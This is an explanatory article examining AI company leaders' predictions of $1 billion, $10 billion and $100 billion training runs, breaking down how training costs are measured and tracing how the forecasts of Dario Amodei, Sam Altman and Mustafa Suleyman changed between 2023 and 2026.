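# AI company leaders' predictions of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion training runs

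## What is a training run, and what does its price include?

Between 2023 and 2025, the leaders of several AI companies predicted how fast the price of training the largest AI models would rise. The best-known prediction came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He usually put the price of a training run at about $1 billion in 2024, up to $10 billion in 2025 or 2026, and $100 billion around 2027. People associated the best models of 2023 with a price of $100 million, so his prediction implied a roughly tenfold increase each year. Leaders of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Inflection (a start-up), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) also gave figures. Most of the dates have now passed, but checking the predictions requires knowing what each figure included. "The cost of training a model" can mean at least five different amounts,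 and the largest can be more than ten times the smallest.

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and a program that uses them to predict the next fragment of a text. Training repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. A training run is one continuous use of many chips to produce one model's parameters this way. Developers do many smaller runs to test ideas. Unless stated otherwise, "training run" here means the final run, which produces the model the company releases.

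Engineers measure the work of training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation that total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, takes a hundred times as many FLOP. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seventy times as much as GPT-3.

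No single chip could do that in a useful time, so developers network many chips into a cluster that works on one training run. Patel and Nishball estimate that GPT-4 was trained on about 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip in a cluster holds part of the model or works through part of the text, and the chips have to combine their corrections throughout the run. The cluster therefore needs a fast and expensive network, and one fault can stall the whole cluster. Patel and Nishball calculate that even if each network link failed only once in five years on average, a new cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure within about 26 minutes.

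Turning FLOP into dollars takes three more numbers: the chip's peak speed, the share of that peak it reaches in practice (its utilisation), and the price of an hour's use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The H100, the Nvidia chip that most large training clusters used in 2023 and 2024, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in a common number format. At 40% utilisation, repeating GPT-4's training on H100s would take about 15 million chip-hours, or $30 million at $2 an hour. A fixed amount of computing gets cheaper as chips improve, but developers have added computing to their largest runs faster than its price has fallen. Those runs have therefore become more expensive, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 according to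 Cottier and colleagues.

### Five prices for one cluster

In mid-2024, several companies were racing to build clusters of about 100,000 H100s. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers, the network and the building, the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster, meaning the full price of building it, is $4 billion. The $40,000 figure is round but defensible. Patel and Nishball, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected the servers alone to cost more than $4 billion. SemiAnalysis elsewhere estimated that an eight-chip server with its storage and networking costs $250,000 at a typical large cloud company, or about $31,000 a chip. Some clusters have cost much more in total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion for xAI's Colossus as of March 2025.

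If the company runs its cluster for 90 days to train one model, it uses 216 million chip-hours (100,000 × 90 × 24). At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price of the run is $432 million. Two dollars was roughly the going rate at the time, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, used a range of $1.50 to $3 for a 2024 run. Rates change, however. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the same run would cost $592 million. A prediction in dollars can therefore come closer to the truth because rents rose, even if nobody trained a larger model.

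A company that owns its chips pays no rent. For such a company the amortised cost is more apt: the share of the purchase price that the run uses up, plus the energy. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year as better chips appear, which their formula turns into about 32% of its value for each year of use:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

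If new chips cost $40,000 each, depreciation over the 90 days comes to about $320 million. Electricity adds about $31 million, a quarter of the $123.9 million that Patel and Nishball estimate for a full year, for a total of about $350 million. If the chips were already a year old, they would start at 72% of their original price, and the total would fall to about $260 million. Both totals are slightly high because they assume the building loses value as fast as the chips. The assumed depreciation rate, a third of the chips' value each year, may also be too high, since the chips rented for about $2 an hour in 2024 and $2.74 in 2026.

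For the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, rental prices were about twice the amortised costs. The gap is smaller in the example because $2 an hour is a low rent for $40,000 of equipment.

Neither figure includes the work before the final run. Development cost adds experiments, failed runs, data and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that computing for the whole development costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as for the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence is thin and comes mostly from GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's imitation of GPT-3) and BLOOM, an open model. Multiplying the example's $432 million by these factors gives $520 million to $1.7 billion, with $950 million at the median. Staff pay is extra. In the four models they examined closely, pay for research and engineering staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the amortised development cost, though they caution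 against applying that proportion to later models.

The widest measure is R&D compute, which is all the computing a company uses for research and training in a year, across all its models. It excludes inference, which means running finished models to answer users or generate data. If the company in the example had only this cluster and used it only for research and training, its R&D compute would cost about $1.75 billion a year at $2 an hour.

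| Measure | What it counts | The 100,000-H100 example |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | Value the chips lose during the final run, plus energy | about $350 million |
| Rental price | Chip-hours of the final run at the market rate | about $430 million |
| Development cost | Final run, experiments, failed runs, data, staff | about $950 million for computing alone |
| Yearly R&D compute | All research and training computing in a year | about $1.75 billion |
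| Capital cost | Building the cluster | $4 billion |

An executive could accurately call this a $4 billion project, using the price of the cluster, or a $0.4 billion project, using the price of the run. The difference is almost exactly tenfold, and company leaders expected each tenfold increase to take about a year. Someone who mistakes the cluster's price for the run's will therefore think a prediction came true about a year before it did.

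Final runs take up a smaller share of a real company's budget than the example suggests. Denain and Wu estimate that they made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. At OpenAI's proportion, $432 million of final runs would imply an R&D compute budget of about $4.5 billion, which seems hard to reconcile with a multiplier of 2.2. The difference is partly because a yearly budget includes basic research and models that are never released, and much of that spending belongs to no particular release. The multiplier is also based on models from 2020 to 2022 and is probably too low for later ones.

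### Where prices stood in 2023

The usual price for GPT-3, $4.6 million, came from Lambda, a company that rents out chips, not from OpenAI. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li divided the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 by a speed of 28 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's V100 chip. That gave 355 chip-years, which Li multiplied by $1.50 an hour. The $4.6 million is therefore a hypothetical rental price for the final run alone, at the lowest rate Li could find.

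At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2023, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the rumour that training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. He answered that it had cost more than that and did not elaborate, according to Kundu in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Altman gave no upper limit and did not say which expenses he was counting.

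Judging by the independent estimates, Altman's answer best fits the cost of developing GPT-4, though this is a guess. Cottier and colleagues put the final run at $40 million amortised and the purchase of its hardware at $800 million. They put the hardware used up over the whole development at $90 million, and adding staff takes the total above $100 million. Altman could still have meant the final run, because the 90% range on such amortised estimates is 0.3 to 4 times the central value, or $12 million to $160 million here.

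The $4.6 million figure for GPT-3 and the "more than" $100 million figure for GPT-4 measure different things, but this barely affects the comparison. Using the amortised cost of hardware over the whole development for both models, Cottier and colleagues estimate $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. The ratio is a little over twenty in both comparisons. A hundred million dollars is a fair starting point for the predicted rise to $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, as long as it isn't taken as the cost of a single run.

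### What companies disclose

Before GPT-4, outsiders could work out how much computing was used to train OpenAI's largest model from its published size and amount of training data. OpenAI then stopped publishing these figures. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of hardware or training compute, and cites competition and safety as the reasons. Amodei disclosed slightly more in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a response to claims about a Chinese competitor, he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's to train", but declined to give an exact number.

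Developers who release their models for anyone to download tend to publish more, though usually in chip-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million hours on the newer H200 for Apertus-70B, both without a price. For Olmo 3.1, it lists about 1.4 million H100-hours and a price of about $2.75 million. That is about $2 per chip-hour, so even a published price may be an estimate based on rental rates, not a record of what anyone paid.

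The Chinese company DeepSeek published the same calculation for one of its models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a variant of the H100, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The same paragraph says that this total excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments. People nevertheless compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. SemiAnalysis replied that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and Amodei replied that the 50,000 chips it reportedly held had cost around $1 billion. Both figures are capital costs, so they don't contradict the $5.576 million, which is the rental price of one run.

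Company-wide totals are even rarer. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Figures for the American companies come from press reports about information shown to investors. Epoch AI used such reports to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025. The OpenAI estimate relies partly on projections for the last quarter.

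Everything else has to be estimated from chip counts, durations and prices that are themselves uncertain. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI consulted satellite images of a data centre in Arizona but could only narrow the cluster to 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the run to 90 to 165 days. Such methods can rarely be tested against a known cost. One exception is OPT-175B, whose training log implies a cost of $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues' methods gave $1.5 million for the rental price and $0.7 million for the amortised cost. Errors of that size matter less when comparing costs that differ tenfold. Estimates of this kind can usually distinguish a $100 million run from a $1 billion one, but not a $700 million run from a $1 billion one.

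Each prediction should be judged by the measure the speaker named. Some wording leaves the measure open, such as Amodei's August 2023 remark that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", quoted by Meyer (2024) in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. A prediction like this should be judged by every measure, and it can be right on one and wrong on another.

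## What did Anthropic's Dario Amodei predict, and how did his dates move?

Amodei never published a formal forecast of training costs. His figures come from a handful of interviews and one essay between August 2023 and January 2025, and he often gave them in passing. People usually quote them as a tenfold increase about every year, from $100 million to $100 billion. No single interview contains quite that sequence. It combines statements from several conversations, and it omits most of his hedges and one change in what the price was for.

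### Two conversations in August 2023

The earliest figure comes from *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis). Patel posted the video on 7 August 2023. They probably recorded it around the start of August, because Patel refers to Amodei's Senate testimony of 25 July as "last week".

Patel had asked which of two opposing effects would win. Each further increase in computing improves a model's predictions by less, but better models can speed up AI research. Amodei thought the answer was very unclear. He said the acceleration came mostly from more and more money entering the field, and he expected spending on the largest models to rise "by like a factor of 100 or something", though he gave no year. He immediately added that he was not recommending this and that safety and government decisions could prevent it, but that "left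 to itself, this is what the economy is going to do".

Converting the factor of 100 into dollars requires a starting cost. Later in the interview, Patel suggested that GPT-4 and Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, had cost about $100 million each. Amodei replied, "That general order of magnitude in very broad terms is not wrong." He was agreeing only loosely, since his answer would also have fit a cost of $40 million or $250 million.

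Patel supplied the $10 billion figure, which is a hundred times $100 million. He asked what Anthropic would do in two to three years, when its giant competitors were doing "$10 billion training runs". Amodei didn't dispute the figure, but that is only slight evidence that he believed it. He answered that Anthropic could give up working with the most advanced models, or find a way to keep pace and accept the trade-offs. He also thought that models of that size might bring a real chance of serious danger, which could lead companies or governments to slow the scaling down, and he said Anthropic would support that. The video's title included "$10 Billion Models", which made it easy to attribute Patel's number to Amodei.

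The better evidence is a talk he gave the same month. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had invited him to an event for company founders, where Anjney Midha, one of its partners, interviewed him. The series was recorded live in San Francisco in August, according to the episode notes to a16z's *AI Revolution*, but the talk is often dated to autumn because the firm posted the transcript on 25 September 2023.

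The transcript in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) contains the first cost predictions tied to specific years. Amodei declined to give exact numbers but said that, "by all accounts", the most expensive models of the day cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He said several companies would probably have models "on the order of $1B" in 2024, and that there would be models "on the order of several billion, perhaps even $10B" in 2025. Anthropic had already used a figure of $1 billion in a pitch to investors that spring.

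He then referred to "that factor of 100", so the undated factor he gave Patel and the dated prices he gave Midha are almost certainly the same forecast. That forecast was about spending. He expected the amount of computing to grow even faster, because the new H100 chips did more work per dollar, partly by storing numbers with fewer digits.

For 2025, Amodei mainly expected "several billion", with $10 billion at the top of his range. Meyer's account in *Fortune* in April 2024 lacks this distinction. According to Meyer, Amodei had suggested "in August" that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". Meyer doesn't say where Amodei said this. The interview with Patel is a poor match because Amodei gave no years for prices in it. The a16z talk matches the month, both years and both amounts. The exact words are not in its published transcript,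 so Amodei may have made the remark somewhere else that August, but most likely both versions come from that talk. If so, they are one prediction, and listing them separately under August and September makes Amodei look more insistent than he was.

Amodei told Patel that he expected scaling to keep working and would be very surprised by a fundamental obstacle, but also that "we could hit a wall tomorrow". He named two practical ways progress could stall, a shortage of data and the exhaustion of all available computing power, and said he wouldn't bet on either. These doubts are about whether larger models would be better, but they also affect his cost predictions, since nobody would pay $10 billion for a model no better than the last one.

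### From forecast to report

The first step of Amodei's forecast was due by the spring of 2024. He discussed it in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024), an episode of *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein's podcast, The Ezra Klein Show, released on 12 April. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* reports his remarks on prices. Amodei said finished models still cost about $100 million, now give or take a factor of "two or three". Models in training, which would come out later that year or early the next, were "closer in cost to $1 billion", and he added, "So that's already happening." He expected prices to move "more towards $5 or $10 billion" in 2025 and 2026.

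Only the last of these is a forecast. The statement about models in training is a report by someone in a position to know, at least about his own company. It needs a different check from a forecast because it was either right or wrong on the day he made it, whatever happened later. It is good evidence that at least one company had budgeted close to $1 billion for a model, but weaker evidence that anyone spent that much, because a run in progress can be cut short and a company can decide not to release the result. Amodei did not say whose models he meant. "Closer" is also imprecise, since any figure above $550 million is arithmetically closer to $1 billion than to $100 million.

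The more natural reading is that Amodei expected $5 billion in 2025 and $10 billion in 2026, which fits what he had told the founders about 2025. He may have meant instead that either amount was possible in either year, including $10 billion in 2025. Either way, his forecast now included 2026, eight months after the a16z talk.

In June 2024 Amodei spoke to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, on the podcast of Norges Bank's investment arm. He again said that training a model cost about $100 million, while some models then in training were "more like a billion", as Entrepreneur quotes him. He then gave the prediction that made the $100 billion figure famous. If spending went to "$10 or $100 billion", which he thought would "happen in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027", and algorithms and chips kept improving, he said there was a good chance of models "better than most humans at most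 things".

Amodei was making a claim about what AI would be able to do, and the training price was one of its conditions. He did forecast that price ("I think that will happen"), but very broadly, with two amounts that differ tenfold and a period of three years. A single $10 billion model in December 2027 would satisfy the forecast. So would a $100 billion model in 2025, though he is very unlikely to have meant that, since it would have been a hundredfold rise in about a year. The most sensible reading is $10 billion near the start of the period and $100 billion near the end. This is the closest he came to predicting a model that would cost $100 billion to train, and he attached "maybe" to 2027, the only year in which it was at all likely.

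Tangen remarked that few could afford such sums. The press made the prediction both firmer and vaguer. Tom's Hardware ran a headline saying that $100 billion models were "coming soon". ITPro wrote that costs could reach $100 billion "over the next decade", then a few lines later gave the years as 2025 to 2027. Tom's Hardware also judged the $1 billion figure to be on track for 2024, citing a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for one of Nvidia's newest chips and the 3.8 million chips delivered to data centres the year before. A billion dollars buys roughly 25,000 to 33,000 chips at that price, but the purchase price is a poor guide to the cost of a run that uses them for three months.

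### November 2024 and January 2025

Amodei gave his most detailed set of dates in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He guessed that the leading companies were working at a scale of about $1 billion, within a factor of three, counting both existing models and those still in training. He expected a few billion in 2025 and possibly more than $10 billion in 2026. He said there were ambitions to build $100 billion clusters by 2027, and he thought all of this would happen. The Marketing AI Institute, which teaches marketers about AI, summarized the first two figures as costs per training run. That is a reasonable reading, although Amodei spoke of the "scale" at which companies were operating.

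His doubts were more explicit than in 2023. He told Fridman that scaling laws are "empirical regularities" and that he would bet on their continuing but was "not certain of that". Bloomberg quoted these words in an article about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic struggling to build more advanced models. The article also reported that Anthropic had removed its planned large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, from its website, which a spokesperson called a marketing decision. Amodei said the company still planned to release the model but repeatedly declined to give a date. Claude 3.5 Opus could well have been one of the expensive models he had described as in training, but neither he nor Anthropic said so.

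In his essay on DeepSeek two months later, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is hard to reconcile with his other figures. He also denied a rumour that its training had involved a larger or more expensive model, so the figure did not leave out the cost of one. Willison (2025) quotes a writer who had heard from Anthropic that its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also cost a few tens of millions, "though future models will be much bigger".

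In November, Amodei had put the cost of the industry's largest models between $330 million and $3 billion, while the best model his own company had on sale had cost perhaps a tenth of the low end of that range. Both figures could have been right. He described Sonnet as a mid-sized model, and the interviews were about the most expensive models, including unreleased ones and other companies'. He may also have counted only the final training run in the essay and included other costs on the podcast. But the essay is evidence against the common practice of treating each price on the ladder as the minimum cost of competing, because in 2024 a company could have one of the best models in the world for less than the $100 million that Amodei had given as the going price in 2023.

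In the essay, Amodei also predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. As in the conversation with Tangen, he tied the sum to a level of ability, but this time he gave no price for a model or a training run.

### The dates side by side

| When and where | Price at the time | Forecast | What the money buys |
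|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, Patel | About $100 million, suggested by the host | A rise "by like a factor of 100", with no year | The largest models |
| August 2023, posted in September, Amodei and Midha | About $100 million, within a factor of 2 | About $1 billion in 2024; several billion, "perhaps even $10B", in 2025 | A model |
| April 2024, The Ezra Klein Show | About $100 million, within a factor of 2 or 3; closer to $1 billion for models in training | $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | Training a model |
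| June 2024, Norges Bank podcast | About $100 million; about $1 billion for some models in training | $10 or $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027" | Training a model |
| November 2024, Lex Fridman | About $1 billion, within a factor of 3, including models in training | A few billion in 2025; possibly above $10 billion in 2026; ambitions of $100 billion by 2027 | Models up to 2026, a cluster in 2027 |
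| January 2025, essay on DeepSeek | A few tens of millions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | At least tens of billions, most likely in 2026 or 2027 | Sonnet's training; then millions of chips and whatever else very capable AI requires |

Amodei's date for a $10 billion model moved from 2025 in the a16z talk of August 2023 to 2026 in the Fridman interview of November 2024, so the model came only about three months nearer in fifteen months. The slip is smaller than it looks, because he had never been confident of 2025. His main expectation for that year barely changed, from "several billion" to "a few billion", but he dropped the possibility of a much higher figure. Readers who know only *Fortune*'s version will think he missed a firm prediction by a year, and the Fridman interview alone doesn't show that his date moved.

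Amodei's date for $1 billion models also slipped, but by less. In August 2023 he expected them "from multiple players" during 2024, a phrase he did not repeat in later statements. By April 2024 he was saying that some might not come out until early 2025, and in November he was still counting models in training together with finished ones.

Besides delaying the dates, Amodei lowered his forecast of how fast costs would grow. In the first forecast, the cost rises tenfold in a year, from $100 million to $1 billion, and then by another three to ten times. In the last forecast, from November, it rises about threefold a year, from $1 billion in 2024 to a few billion in 2025 and more than $10 billion in 2026. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of past runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a $100 million model in 2023 leads to one of about $580 million in 2025. The first forecast's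 "several billion" for that year was at least five times as much, and its upper figure of $10 billion was seventeen times as much. The November forecast is much closer to that trend, on which a $1 billion model in 2024 would lead to one of $5.8 billion in 2026, a little over half of what Amodei thought possible.

By the end of 2024, Amodei was no longer predicting that the cost of a model would rise tenfold each year. The forecast he gave Fridman still included one tenfold increase, between 2026 and 2027, but at that point he switched from talking about models to talking about clusters.

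### From a model to a cluster

At rental prices, the 90-day run in the earlier example cost about a ninth as much as the cluster it ran on. At that ratio, a 90-day run on a $100 billion cluster would cost about $11 billion. A $100 billion run would need either a cluster costing more than $900 billion for 90 days or a $100 billion cluster for well over two years, by which time better chips would have overtaken the cluster's own. The ratio changes with rents, chip prices and the length of the run, but none of these is likely to close a ninefold gap.

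In terms of runs, Amodei's prediction to Fridman for 2027 is close to the one he had just made for 2026, a run of somewhat more than $10 billion. It no longer included the $100 billion model from the June interview. He didn't announce a change, and he may not have thought of it as one. He may have meant clusters all along, since an executive signing contracts for chips and buildings could easily use "a $100 billion model" as shorthand for the equipment needed to make it.

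The first interview provides some support for this. When Patel asked about security, Amodei said that "the networks of data centers" would soon "cost as much as aircraft carriers". The newest American carrier had cost about $13 billion. A 90-day run on a cluster at that price would cost about $1.4 billion, far less than the $10 billion Patel had mentioned half an hour earlier. The two remarks are consistent if Amodei was thinking of $10 billion in hardware.

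But the same reading makes Amodei's early predictions much less impressive. Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million. If "a $1 billion model" means a model trained on about $1 billion of equipment, OpenAI had nearly made one before Amodei predicted it for 2024. His starting figure of $100 million also makes no sense as the price of a cluster in 2023, but it fits the cost of developing GPT-4 quite well. Most plausibly, he began with the cost of developing a model and switched to the cost of building a cluster as the numbers grew, without saying when he switched.

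The January 2025 essay describes the cost of buying a cluster rather than the cost of a single training run. At $40,000 a chip, one million chips cost $40 billion and two million cost $80 billion, so "millions of chips" is consistent with "tens of billions of dollars (at least)" if the chips are bought. Renting a million chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost $4.3 billion. Reading the essay as a prediction of training runs in the tens of billions therefore greatly overstates it, unless the runs use several million chips at once or last much longer than three months.

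In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, Amodei again spoke about the cost of individual models. He talked of models that cost $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion to train, "which now we're getting to", according to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. This put $10 billion close at hand in a year for which he had told Fridman to expect a few billion. Later in 2025 he described each new model as a reinvestment that kept the company unprofitable, The Decoder reported. By February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was warning that a company could go bankrupt by buying computing power for a breakthrough that came a year late.

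## What did the leaders of OpenAI and Inflection predict?

OpenAI's leaders were well placed to predict what later models would cost, because OpenAI made GPT-4, whose price was the starting point for the predictions. They seem not to have done so. Sam Altman often talked about sums of up to trillions of dollars between 2023 and 2025, but the large sums associated with him are budgets for a whole company or an industry. No dated price for a single future training run has surfaced from him or OpenAI's other executives, though he may have given one in one of his many interviews. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection, predicted how much larger training runs would become and by when. He mentioned only one price, to say that nobody would reach it soon.

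### Altman on the cost of the next model

At the MIT event in April 2023 where he said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, Altman announced "the end of the era" of giant models. Fortune (2023) took him to mean that ever-bigger language models were not the future. That sounds like a prediction that training costs would level off, which would mean Altman disagreed with Amodei.

But Altman was talking about the number of parameters. He compared the race for more of them to chip makers' race for faster clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. Kundu reports that he expected models to improve despite a marked reduction in parameters, while The Decoder reports that he said the number could keep growing. Either way, the cost of training also depends on the amount of training text, so we can't infer it from his remark.

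Altman came closest to a forecast in a Stanford University talk posted on 1 May 2024, Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). The host, Ravi Belani, suggested that GPT-3 had cost $100 million and GPT-4 $400 million, and invited Altman to correct him. Altman didn't, but his silence is poor evidence for either number, since $100 million is more than twenty times the usual estimate for GPT-3. Belani then asked whether the cost would keep growing with each model, and Altman said "Yes." When Belani asked whether it would grow multiplicatively, Altman said "Probably."

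That answer gives no multiplier or date, so it is consistent with almost any forecast. Costs grow multiplicatively if they rise by a factor of 2.4 a year, as they had in the past, or if they rise tenfold.

Belani also asked Altman whether he worried that OpenAI had burned $520 million the year before. Altman replied that he didn't care whether it burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills and would eventually create far more value than that. These figures rise in tenfold steps like Amodei's, but they are yearly losses for the whole company, and Altman was saying what he would tolerate, not what he expected.

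Two years later, in May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, compared with about $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). This isn't directly comparable with Altman's top figure of $50 billion, because a company's burn is what it spends beyond its income, while Brockman gave total spending on computing, including the computing that serves customers. Brockman's two figures imply growth of about 2.3 times a year over nine years, which is close to the rate Cottier and colleagues found for individual training runs and far below tenfold.

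### Budgets of $100 billion and more

Reports linked OpenAI to the figure of $100 billion before Amodei used it. On 4 May 2023 Erin Woo and Amir Efrati of The Information, a technology news site, reported, citing Altman's associates, that he had privately suggested OpenAI might try to raise as much as $100 billion "in the coming years" to develop artificial general intelligence advanced enough to improve its own capabilities. According to Telangana Today, Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and had since become a critic, corroborated this by tweeting that Altman had told him the same.

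Still, the report describes a possible fundraising target and gives no year for it. A company also spends the money it raises on salaries, experiments, serving customers and several years' worth of models, so OpenAI could have raised the full $100 billion without spending even $10 billion on one training run.

Daniel (2024) wrote in February that Altman wanted to raise up to $7 trillion for a project to make AI chips and was already talking to investors. Asked about the project at Stanford, Altman said it covered energy, data centres, chips, chip design and new kinds of networks. The $7 trillion was therefore for rebuilding much of an industry's supply chain, and the cost of a single model can't be worked out from it.

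It did prompt an outsider to make the forecast that Altman hadn't. *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the cost of training GPT-2 at $40,000, GPT-3 at $4 million, GPT-4 at $100 million and GPT-5, on what it calls "one extremely unreliable estimate", at $2.5 billion. Extending the series at about thirtyfold per generation gives $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. People sometimes repeat such figures as if they were OpenAI's plans. The figures also imply slower growth than they seem to, because almost three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. At that pace, costs would grow a little over threefold a year, and GPT-6 would arrive in late 2028.

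In January 2025 Altman joined the heads of SoftBank and Oracle at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in computing infrastructure over four years. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, explained the sum two months later in Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on the race to build artificial general intelligence* (2025). She called it shorthand for about 10 gigawatts of computing and said that every stage of a model's development needed more and more computing power. OpenAI's researchers were short of chips, but most of her examples of the shortage concerned customers. The company had held back its video generator, Sora, for most of a year and kept a research tool out of its business subscriptions because it lacked the chips to run them.

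Altman made the same distinction in August 2025. He told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres in the "not very distant future", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Expects to Spend 'Trillions' on Infrastructure* (2025). But Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes him as saying that most of what the company was building was for inference. He added that OpenAI would be very profitable if it didn't have to pay for training.

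Three weeks after Altman spoke of trillions, *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) reported the more modest projection OpenAI had given investors. The two statements are compatible if partners pay for most of the buildings, or if the "not very distant future" begins after 2029. Even so, Altman's remarks to reporters are a poor guide to what the company had budgeted.

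The projections then rose steeply. The Decoder, citing The Information's account of internal documents, reported that OpenAI expected training alone to cost nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade. In February 2026 a source told Reuters that the company aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on all computing through 2030, according to The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year Brockman says* (2026). If the two totals are comparable, training would take almost three-quarters of the money, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that most of the new capacity was for inference, but the training figure may include staff and data.

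OpenAI could spend $440 billion on training through 2030 without any single run costing $100 billion. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. At that share, all of OpenAI's final runs through 2030 would cost about $42 billion in total. A single $100 billion run would use 23% of the training budget for those years. OpenAI could choose to spend that much on one run, but none of its leaders' known statements suggests that it planned to.

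### Suleyman's multiples

Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In 2022 he started Inflection with Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, and Karén Simonyan, a DeepMind researcher. The company made a chatbot called Pi. In September 2023 it had only about 40 employees, but it had raised about $1.53 billion, including $1.3 billion at the end of June 2023 that came partly as credit for cloud computing.

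Inflection planned to use a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which Nvidia and CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, were building. Suleyman called this "approximately three times more compute" than GPT-4's training had used, in a remark to Reuters that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs*. Taken literally, he was comparing a speed with an amount of work, as if someone had said that a car was three times as fast as a journey. The comparison needs a duration:

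22,000 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 40% utilisation × 90 days ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suleyman's first claim was sound, since training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a three-month run on this cluster would have been about three times as large.

Suleyman's later claims were much bolder. In early September 2023 he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that "we", apparently meaning the industry, would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years. He said Inflection itself, "with the compute that we have", would be training models 100 times larger than the current frontier models within 18 months. Wiblin used the phrase "10x or 100x" in a later question and Suleyman didn't correct it, though people often say that Suleyman promised models 10 times and then 100 times larger than GPT-4.

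Suleyman almost certainly used "larger" to mean more training compute rather than more parameters. He tied the claim to Inflection's chips and elsewhere in the interview compared models by their total training FLOP. He also said that developers could now match GPT-3's abilities with about a hundredth of its parameters, while the compute needed for training had not fallen much. This reading is also more charitable, because a model with 100 times as many parameters would normally need far more than 100 times the compute.

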